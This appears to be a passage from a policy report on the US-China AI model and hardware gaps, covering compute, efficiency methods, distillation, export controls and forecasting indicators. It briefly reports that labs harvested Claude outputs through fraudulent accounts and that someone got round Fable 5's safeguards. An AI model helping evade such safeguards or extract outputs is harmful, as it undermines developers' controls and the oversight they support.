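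Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing their own research. A follower can skip some experiments because the leader's products show which directions work, but a lab that wants to find a direction first has to run them. A shortage of total compute therefore hurts a lab's chances of leading more than its chances of following closely.

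A fair comparison also requires both sides to have the same goal. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than aim for artificial general intelligence. That describes officials better than labs, since Moonshot advertises Kimi K3 as "frontier intelligence". But if a lab puts its effort into cheap models, its results on the hardest tests will understate what it could have achieved with the same chips.

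DeepSeek's lag is the hardest to explain with the formula. A 36-fold compute deficit against OpenAI implies a lag of 16 months at a = 3 and 11 months at a = 10, but CAISI measured eight months for V4 Pro, and DeepSeek suggested three to six months on reasoning tests in its own report. The deficit in training runs may be smaller than the deficit in total compute, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users to serve. Good engineering and distillation are the other usual explanations. The comparison is also inexact, because the 36-fold figure is a projection for December and V4 Pro came out in April.

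### The engineering that saves compute

Chinese labs had a strong reason to economise on compute. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less training. The technical reports for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 describe three main kinds of saving.

**Sparse expert layers.** An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Moonshot AI reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token, with 16 of 896 experts active. The arithmetic per token depends on the 104 billion active parameters, while much of what the model can store depends on the full 2.8 trillion.

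The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the experts have to be loaded in memory. At four bits per parameter, K3's parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires five Nvidia B300s, or ten of Huawei's 950DTs in the larger version and 15 in the smaller. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more chips. K3 therefore needs a lot of memory, the component Huawei has the most trouble obtaining.

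**More efficient attention.** A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. It also keeps a record of each earlier token in memory, called the KV cache. DeepSeek V4 reduces both the work and the memory by alternating between two methods. The first merges neighbouring records and uses only the most relevant results, while the second merges far more records together and uses all the results. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers instead use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text gets. The other 24 layers keep full attention so that the model can still look up details.

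*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that goes further by sharing its records between layers, storing them at four-bit precision, and running most of a prompt through only part of the network. It uses 8 billion parameters per token to process the prompt and 16 billion to generate the response.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Using fewer bits per number saves memory and can save time. Rounding the numbers after training harms the model, so both labs let it adapt to rounding late in training. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in four-bit numbers but says that current hardware processes these no faster than eight-bit ones. Future chips could in theory process them a third more efficiently.

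| Change | Published figure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts, V4 Pro | 3% of parameters active per token | All of its 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Sparse experts, Kimi K3 | 4% of parameters active per token | All of its 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Attention and precision, V4 Pro | 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the KV cache | DeepSeek V3.2, with a million tokens of text |
| Attention and precision, V4 Flash | 10% of the arithmetic per token and 7% of the KV cache | DeepSeek V3.2, with a million tokens of text |
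| All training and design changes, Kimi K3 | About 2.5 times more efficient scaling | Kimi K2 |

The attention figures look the most impressive but are the easiest to misuse. They apply to texts of a million tokens, and the savings are much smaller on short requests. They also describe running a model rather than training it, although faster running helps training indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many long attempts. The K3 figure is the closest to *a* in the formula. Kimi K2 came out about a year before K3, so Moonshot's gain was about 2.5 times in a year, slightly less than the lowest rate in the first table.

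US labs can use all these methods, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published them and none depends on Chinese hardware. Four-bit storage is, if anything, more useful to labs with the newest Nvidia chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little to show whether they had already found equivalents, but if both sides gain by the same factor, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. A smaller KV cache may help Chinese labs somewhat more, since memory limits the supply of their domestic chips.

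Being short of compute could still make a lab more inventive. Epoch AI notes that a small lab loses less on a wasted run, so it can take bigger risks, and DeepSeek has produced some widely admired methods. However, the US labs run more experiments and pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese labs innovate faster overall. Open publication also makes it easier for US and Chinese labs to copy each other. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, a US lab, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model.

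### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the one major method that helps a follower more than the leader. In the strict sense, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. DeepSeek did this in-house for V4, training separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then using them to teach a single model. An outsider can't do the same with Claude or GPT, because their developers don't expose the probabilities. The dispute with Chinese labs is about the looser practice of training on a stronger model's answers.

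*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for a stronger model's answers in training a student model. They can serve as new training examples, worked reasoning for the student to imitate, a way to clean existing data, and grades for the student's own attempts. The first two matter most in supervised fine-tuning, the stage after general training in which a model imitates good solutions.

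Using a stronger model to teach a smaller one can produce large gains on a narrow target. DeepSeek used R1 to teach smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI found that on the science test GPQA, they matched ordinary models trained with several times more compute. On a mathematics test, they matched models trained with orders of magnitude more. The teaching required only about 4 billion tokens of data.

Distillation helps less when the student is small or the test is broad. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled from larger ones, do worse on tasks that need a lot of remembered knowledge. But human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, the same margin as between the best US and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026. Epoch AI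 guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

Copied answers can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems, gets a reward for success and adjusts. The model being trained has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. A lab that wants a strong reasoning model must therefore build its own practice tasks and run them on its own chips.

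A lab also can't copy answers that the teacher model refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that this explains Kimi K3's weak results on cyber attacks, since Anthropic's safeguards block such requests. This is plausible, but a lab that put its effort elsewhere would get the same results. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models in general, which do well in coding and less well on abstract puzzles. That pattern fits both distillation and a preference for commercially useful skills.

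### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who builds open models, assessed these figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each lab.

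| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming a culprit, and OpenAI has also made accusations. These figures cover only what the companies detected and disclosed. CNAS argues that even a third of the Anthropic total would exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude, but a third would be only about eight to 21 times as large. The labs' shares of the total were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's fine-tuning set.

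The White House backed the accusations in an April memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports the memo's careful wording that distilled products could appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". In July Kratsios went further and accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. A large effect is unlikely because K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which was unavailable for part of that time.

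In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China made the broadest claim. Its third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees held classified briefings and consulted US developers, and their foreword cites federal investigations that found large-scale harvesting of outputs. However, the companies they asked for documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models, so their records are better evidence of why Americans adopt these models than of how Chinese labs trained them. Proof that a lab took millions of answers also doesn't establish how much those answers helped it.

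### Lambert's case that it is not the main driver

Lambert accepts that the copying happened and that the larger volumes could improve a model, but questions how much of the final result they explain. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team. Using the answers well is also a research problem, because training on some models' answers makes the new model worse, and the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from.

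After K3's release, Lambert added in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the effect is shrinking. Fine-tuning on copied answers used to supply much of a model's improvement after general training, but reinforcement learning now supplies a growing part of it. Lambert thinks copied answers help most when a lab enters a new field where US models are far ahead, such as the research physics in the CritPt test. They give the student model a starting point, and most of the work comes afterwards.

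CNAS replies to this kind of doubt by arguing that competitive firms invested heavily in these distillation campaigns, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they gained nothing. This is a good argument that they gained something, but it is weak evidence of how much, because buying a model's answers costs far less than buying chips and can be worthwhile even for a small gain. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more compute, since the teacher model runs on someone else's machines.

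A direct test of how much the copied data helps would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the data. The analyst scaling01 looked at timing instead and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. But the analyst lists several other possible explanations, including the relative ease of catching up, heavy training for visible tests and the choice of the two fastest-growing labs.

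Comparing the Chinese labs with one another is more informative. MiniMax allegedly took almost 90 times as many answers from Claude as DeepSeek did, yet in mid-June both labs' best models scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index. The next day a model from Z.ai, which was not among the labs Anthropic accused in February, scored 51. This comparison isn't controlled, because the labs differ in staff and compute, Z.ai may have trained on other models' answers or copied Claude undetected, and any lab can learn from Claude indirectly through another lab's open model. Still, if copying Claude were the main source of Chinese progress, the lab that took the most answers should have had a clearer advantage.

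On this evidence, Lambert is probably right about DeepSeek, and the House finding is too broad to describe Chinese labs in general. Distillation may have mattered a good deal for Moonshot and MiniMax in coding and tool use, the areas they allegedly targeted.

### What distillation implies for forecasts

The formula gives a rough upper limit on the effect. Suppose distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, which is within Epoch AI's "several-fold" range. At a = 3 and g = 5, a follower with a tenfold deficit would then be 5.3 months behind instead of 10.2, so losing the advantage completely would set it back about five months. If distillation only doubles its effective compute, the loss is three months. If Lambert is right about the trend, this loss will shrink.

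A lab that relies on distillation could still overtake the leader, because a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, probably because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus and improved it quickly. But the extra ability must come from something besides the teacher's answers, such as better reinforcement learning or a new method, and those take experiments. A lab that waits for each new US model before starting its own will also stay behind by at least roughly the time it takes to collect answers and train on them. A forecast that China will take the lead therefore needs a reason beyond continued distillation.

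Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off from US models would be a temporary setback, after which Chinese suppliers would meet the demand for training data. It argues that independent labs would suffer most, because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have large stores of their own data. Scores would not show the effect at first, because labs would keep the answers they already had and could go on learning from open models, including those of rivals that had distilled earlier. The lag would grow over the following releases, mainly in skills that US models had gained since the cut-off. A sudden jump in the lag just after new restrictions would therefore be weak evidence that the restrictions worked.

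When a US lab delays releasing a model, the effect on the published lag depends on whether the follower needs to learn from the model's answers. Suppose a follower is five months behind and the leader starts releasing each model two months after finishing it. A follower that learns from released models has to wait too, so it stays five months behind the release and falls seven months behind the finished model. A follower that makes its own progress stays five months behind the finished model, so its published lag drops to three months. A shrinking published lag could therefore mean that US labs have become more cautious about releasing models while the Chinese labs' pace has not changed.

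Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, partly because of its ability to attack computer systems. By September, Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits at a comparable level, according to a US developer cited in the House report's foreword. Mythos Preview had no public answers for Zhipu to train on, and the safeguards on Fable 5, released in June, blocked advanced requests of this kind. The example covers one skill and rests on one developer's assessment, but it suggests that withholding a model does not reliably keep a Chinese lab more than five months behind, even in a field where distillation should have been hardest.

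Holding models back could also help the leader because US labs can use unreleased models to produce training data and speed up their own research, as Epoch AI and Lambert both note. Moonshot already does some of this. It says an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code late in the model's development. If stronger models speed up research more, the leader's efficiency will grow faster than the follower's, and the lag will lengthen even if the compute ratio stays the same.

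## Testing whether model parity predicts hardware parity

A lab with a tenth of the compute can stay close behind, so a strong Chinese model is weak evidence about Chinese chips at the time of its release. The model and hardware gaps could still be linked over several years. Three views of that link lead to different predictions.

On the models-first view, the hardware gap should start to shrink within a few years of the model gap, because strong models create demand for Chinese chips, attract money and help engineers. On the compute-first view, tighter chip controls should lengthen the model lag and looser ones should shorten it, but only after a delay, because labs can keep using the chips they already have for a while. On the independence view, the two gaps move mostly separately, because copying a method takes months while building a chip factory takes years. The model lag should then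 rise and fall with release dates around a fairly stable average.

The compute-first and independence views are hard to tell apart. By the lag formula, if methods improve threefold a year and the US compute lead rises from five times to eight, the lag grows by only about two months. It has varied by far more than that since 2023.

### The two gaps at five dates

The model lags below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except for January 2025. The January 2025 lag is based on CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which describes DeepSeek's models as broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024. The last column shows the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip divided by that of Huawei's, using specifications from Blablová and Rahman.

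| Date | Model lag | US lead in usable compute | Nvidia's lead per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Between 4 and 14 months | No reliable count | 2.6 times |
| January 2025 | About 4–7 months | No reliable national count | 3.0 times |
| Early March 2026 | About 7 months | 3 times by number of chips, more by computing power | 3.3 times |
| July 2026 | 4.4 months | About 5 times | 3.3 times |
| Early December 2026 | About 9 months | About 8 times | At least 3.3 times |

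The December lag holds only if no newer Chinese model has beaten Kimi K3 on ECI. The compute figures come from sources that count different things, so the rise from three to eight times isn't a measured trend.

More consistent data also suggest a wider gap. IFP put China's AI chip output at 1 to 4 per cent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. DeepSeek also seems to have fallen further behind US labs in computing power. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company and its parent had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 28,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. CSIS projected that five major US labs averaged about 442,000 H100s each at the time, 16 times as many. It projected that OpenAI would have 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek in December 2026, though OpenAI may have more than the average large US lab.

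Between 2023 and January 2025, Chinese and US models converged while US chip export controls tightened. DeepSeek's V3 matched a US model almost ten months older, and R1 shortened that lag within weeks. This favours the view that model parity is independent of hardware parity, or the view that a compute gap leads to a model gap only after a long delay. From January 2025 to March 2026, the lag grew back to about seven months while the compute gap stayed wide, which fits both views.

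The most informative period is March to July 2026. The lag on ECI fell from seven months to 4.4, and the gap also narrowed on the Artificial Analysis index and LiveBench. Chinese labs had no matching gain in compute, because very few of the newly approved H200s had arrived. This is what the independence view predicts. From July to December, the model and hardware gaps both appear to have grown. Most of the likely causes are unrelated to compute, although the pattern taken alone fits the compute-first view best.

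July 2026 is too recent to test the models-first view, but we can test it against what followed the release of R1, which brought China close to the US frontier in January 2025. In the almost two years since, Nvidia's lead per chip has not shrunk, and McGuire expects Huawei's output to fall further as a share of Nvidia's in 2027.

### How good models could lead to better hardware

Chinese models help Chinese hardware most directly through demand, because Huawei gains customers when leading models run well on its chips. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. The next day, shares linked to Huawei's computing business surged, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Two of those stocks had begun a run of gains at the exchange's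 daily limit the week before, so the release can't explain the whole rally. Huawei also can't meet existing demand, so new customers raise its prices sooner than its output.

Beijing adds to this demand. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington relaxed its export rules, Beijing limited imports of the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers. Good models probably make that policy easier to sustain, since Chinese labs can stay competitive without every chip they want.

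Demand is most likely to ease the memory shortage through the memory maker CXMT. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that CXMT's shares rose almost 500 per cent on their first day of trading in the summer of 2026, and that ByteDance then signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. Both could help pay for production lines for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But CXMT also makes ordinary memory, and neither event shows how much of the money will go to HBM. In April, the US House Select Committee on the CCP said that CXMT had not yet reached mass production of HBM.

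Labs can also spend the money they raise on chips. Moonshot's latest funding round reached $3.5 billion, which would buy at most 95,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at the reported price of just over $37,000 each. Together, those chips would have the 4-bit speed of about 14,000 Nvidia B300s. They would also make up about two fifths of the 950DTs that Chinese HBM can equip in 2026, so Moonshot would mostly be taking chips from other Chinese buyers and the national total would hardly change.

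The engineering help is more substantial. On 30 September, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips for six of its low-level code libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship as a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware to a lab that can't buy enough compute, and DeepSeek makes that hardware useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027.

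Better software raises the share of a chip's rated speed that a lab can use. Huawei reported a share of about 30 per cent for a well-tuned training run on some 6,000 Ascends. If better software raised that to 45 per cent everywhere and Nvidia's customers gained nothing, Huawei's useful output would rise from about 4 per cent of Nvidia's to about 6 per cent. That gain would be substantial, but labs could make it only once. AI help with chip design would matter less for now, because Huawei already has more logic dies than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to pair with them.

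The best evidence for the models-first view is Huawei's schedule. IFP had expected a Huawei chip comparable to the H200 no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2027, but Huawei now plans its 960DT for the first quarter of that year. However, Huawei is expected to rely largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory for that chip, so the earlier date doesn't show that China has overcome its HBM limit.

Closing the gap in models could also widen the gap in hardware if strong Chinese models add to US pressure for tighter controls. Rhodium Group observes that powerful AI models have intensified calls in the US for tighter limits on distillation, remote access and inputs to China's chip development.

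### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent used Western hardware. The documented exceptions have become larger since then.

| Model | Chinese chips | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek's Spark 3.5, January 2024 | Not specified | All of the training, reportedly a first |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | About 6,000 Ascends | Training |
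| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Huawei Ascends, number not disclosed | Some training, at an undisclosed stage, according to Reuters |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, June 2026 | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Further training by a Huawei-led team |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0, June 2026 | More than 50,000, probably of the 910B class | The full training run |

Pre-training, in which a model first learns from trillions of tokens, is much harder on chips than later training because every chip in the cluster has to exchange updates constantly. In later reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating answers, which is closer to serving customers. The Huawei-led team's work, described in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), belongs to this later stage. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*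 (Feng, 2026) calls the work a leap but adds that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar conclusion about V4. They estimate that DeepSeek could plausibly serve its customers and do much of its later-stage training on the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips its founder says it was allocated, but they find no proof that it used Huawei chips for pre-training.

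LongCat is the strongest case. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 35 trillion tokens without ever reverting to an earlier saved version. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so its training took roughly 10^25 operations, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro's training did. Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests they were the older 910B or something similar. If so, the run would have taken about 33 days.

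If Meituan's account is right, China can complete a large training run without Nvidia chips. This is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make, because a large 910B cluster probably contains many of the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a shell company. The model was also well short of the frontier, at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish in about five. Including experiments, the project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year. If they were all 950DTs, that would be 21 to 42 per cent of the number that Chinese HBM can equip in 2026. The project would use scarce memory without increasing the supply, and SMIC would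 still lack an EUV machine.

### How stockpiles delayed the effect of controls

Anyone who holds the compute-first view has to explain why Chinese models did so well after the first US chip export controls in October 2022. CSIS argues that DeepSeek's success is largely due to flaws in those controls, which the US took a year to fix.

The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. US officials thought Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that complied. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that can disable defective parts, and it blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow their links. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor redesign.

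Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some chips that buyers didn't use for AI. There was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the two chips were on sale, because they were legal and good enough. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022.

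A fixed stock of chips becomes less useful as training runs grow. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million H800-hours, or less than 12 days on 10,000 H800s. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, the same chips would take about a month to train V4 Pro and four years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. Export controls could therefore have seemed ineffective in early 2025 and still become a serious constraint later.

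China stockpiled chipmaking equipment too. According to the House Select Committee, China spent $38 billion on foreign tools and services in 2024, and its share of ASML's sales of older DUV machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. Those machines will keep making chips for years, so tighter equipment rules would also take effect slowly.

New exports could change the delay. US decisions about them would affect the compute gap far more than any Chinese model has. IFP estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and smuggling stopped, the US would gain 31 times as much computing power as China that year. It put the ratio below four if Washington instead approved the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell for the Chinese market. McGuire calculated that selling three million H200s to China would supply more computing power than China could make for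 itself until at least 2028.

The delay argument is plausible but easy to abuse, because without a date its supporters can answer every good Chinese model by saying that the effect is still to come. Huawei's stock of foreign HBM is running out in 2026, and data centres abroad have until 17 February 2027 to comply with the new US rental rule. If the argument is right, models that Chinese labs train in 2027 should therefore start to lag further behind US models by the end of that year.

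### What Chinese lab leaders say about compute

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions during the company's 2026 fundraising, and a transcript leaked. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that he put China six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent. He also said DeepSeek's computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (TechNews, 2026). He presumably meant the parameters active for each token, since V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

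Liang was more optimistic about Chinese chips, and saw a historic opportunity for them to replace Nvidia's. He said 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering requests. For training, they put it at eight or ten to one, so the same 16,000 chips would be worth 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang made training on domestic chips a priority and expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

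Liang was raising money, so he also had a reason to sound hopeful about ending the shortage. But he expected the session to stay private, and his account of the shortage fits Rhodium Group's report that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named access to compute as a core constraint. They are still trying to build frontier models, though. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, recommitted the company to artificial general intelligence in a July memo to staff.

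Others argue that scarcity helped by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient. Brookings cites necessity as one reason the labs worked on cheaper designs. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some analysts credit both efficiency and training on US models, which federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes part of the progress to the open release of models. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, and wide use helps labs improve the next version.

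Some evidence suggests that controls changed behaviour. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to modify them. Around major US policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US. This shows more activity around open models, but not that developers got more capability out of each chip. CSIS says that DeepSeek's savings in early 2025 were in line with the industry's existing trend, and that US labs had independently found some of the same methods.

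Scarcity can explain why Chinese labs chose to work on efficiency, but not how they would gain on US labs that can use the same methods on more chips. The two explanations are also compatible, since a lab can become more inventive and still be further behind than it would have been with enough compute.

### Why the gap widened in autumn 2026

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Huxiu also points to the redesigned Artificial Analysis index and to AI that speeds up research inside US labs. Some of these causes fit the timing much better than others.

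**Test redesign.** The gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew by 15 points between late October and December, and the new version of the index accounts for nine of them. The redesign can't explain why the gap on ECI grew from about 5 points in July to about 17 in November.

The US compute lead didn't jump that autumn, so it can't easily explain a sudden change in the model gap. The rental rule took effect ten days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, too late to affect models already on the market. A larger stock of chips may still have helped US labs produce several strong models in quick succession.

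**Tighter access to US outputs.** Chinese labs evidently still had access in November. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using US models' answers. Z.ai and MiniMax also made large gains in early December. The effects of a cut-off would probably take several releases to appear, so a cut-off would better explain a future widening of the gap than this one.

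**Held-back models.** In summer, US labs probably had better models in-house than they had released. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April, and it suspended Fable 5 days after launch when someone found a way round its safeguards. Releasing held-back models later would widen the public gap without any change in the labs' relative abilities, and some of July's apparent convergence would not have been real. This probably contributed to the wider gap in autumn, but outsiders don't know when the autumn models were ready.

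**Faster research.** The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and studying internal data.

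Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of ECI, has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

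The speed-up is only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as development being twice as fast as a year ago, without mentioning that it applies only to well-specified tasks.

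Outsiders can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks some of its methods would be worth copying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced K3, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

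OpenAI figures reported by Huxiu show a similar change in how the company's staff work. Between May and October, the time AI agents worked for each researcher per day rose about elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose much less, to 1.68 times its 2025 level.

By a rough calculation, faster research could account for two to four points of the autumn widening. The US record on ECI rose by about 12 points between K3's release and Fable 5.2's. At Epoch AI's usual rate of 14 points a year, it would have risen by 4.4 points. It would have risen by 6.2 points at 1.4 times that rate, and by 8.4 at 1.9 times. More than a third of the widening would therefore have happened at the ordinary US pace, because no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had beaten K3. The remaining three to six points probably reflect the timing of releases,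 including any models that labs had held back, though a change in Epoch AI's method could account for a point or so.

If AI agents speed up research, that could strengthen the compute-first view. Agents run on chips, so a lab with 36 times as much compute can use many more of them to develop its next model. So far, followers have made up for a shortage of compute largely by copying methods. That would be harder if the leader's advantage came from the amount of AI research it could run.

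### What one pair of countries can show

Chinese models came close to parity with US models in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but hardware parity did not soon follow. This one case is enough to reject a strict rule that it always does. It doesn't show that hardware parity never follows, because a chip factory planned after R1 might not yet be in full production. So far, the record best fits the view that model parity and hardware parity are independent, but it doesn't rule out that compute affects the model gap by two or three months, since changes in release dates could easily hide an effect that small.

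More measurements of the same gap would help less than they seem to, because one record-setting Chinese model can determine the measured lag for months. The effects of tighter US controls, the arrival of reasoning models and changes in how labs release models are also hard to separate, because all three happened within four years. No comparable country with similar engineering talent went through the same period without the controls.

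Comparing labs within China avoids some of these problems. The rental rule should hurt ByteDance and Alibaba, which train models in data centres abroad, more than labs that rent little. The lag formula implies that if ByteDance's Seed permanently lost half its compute, it would eventually fall about three months further behind, while a lab that rented nothing would fall no further. It would favour the compute-first view if the heavy renters lose ground to other Chinese labs over several releases from mid-2027 onwards, and independence if the ranking of Chinese labs is unrelated to how much compute they lost. The comparison will be imperfect, because ByteDance can claim the exemption for recommender systems and outbid smaller labs for Huawei's chips.

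The models-first view needs a different test, based on Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to reach about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Output clearly above that forecast, with evidence that orders or investment from AI labs paid for the extra capacity, would be the first good sign that success in models had led to progress in hardware.

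## Choosing leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome it helps to predict. The model gap and the hardware gap have mostly moved separately, so each needs its own indicators, and a figure that is useful for one can be worthless for the other. A good indicator passes five tests:

1. It moves before the outcome. An order for chipmaking machines comes years before the chips, while a benchmark score comes out with the model it describes.
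2. It has a causal route to the outcome. Without one, a past correlation can break down at any time.
3. It is hard to game. Labs, chipmakers and governments all have reasons to influence the numbers people watch.
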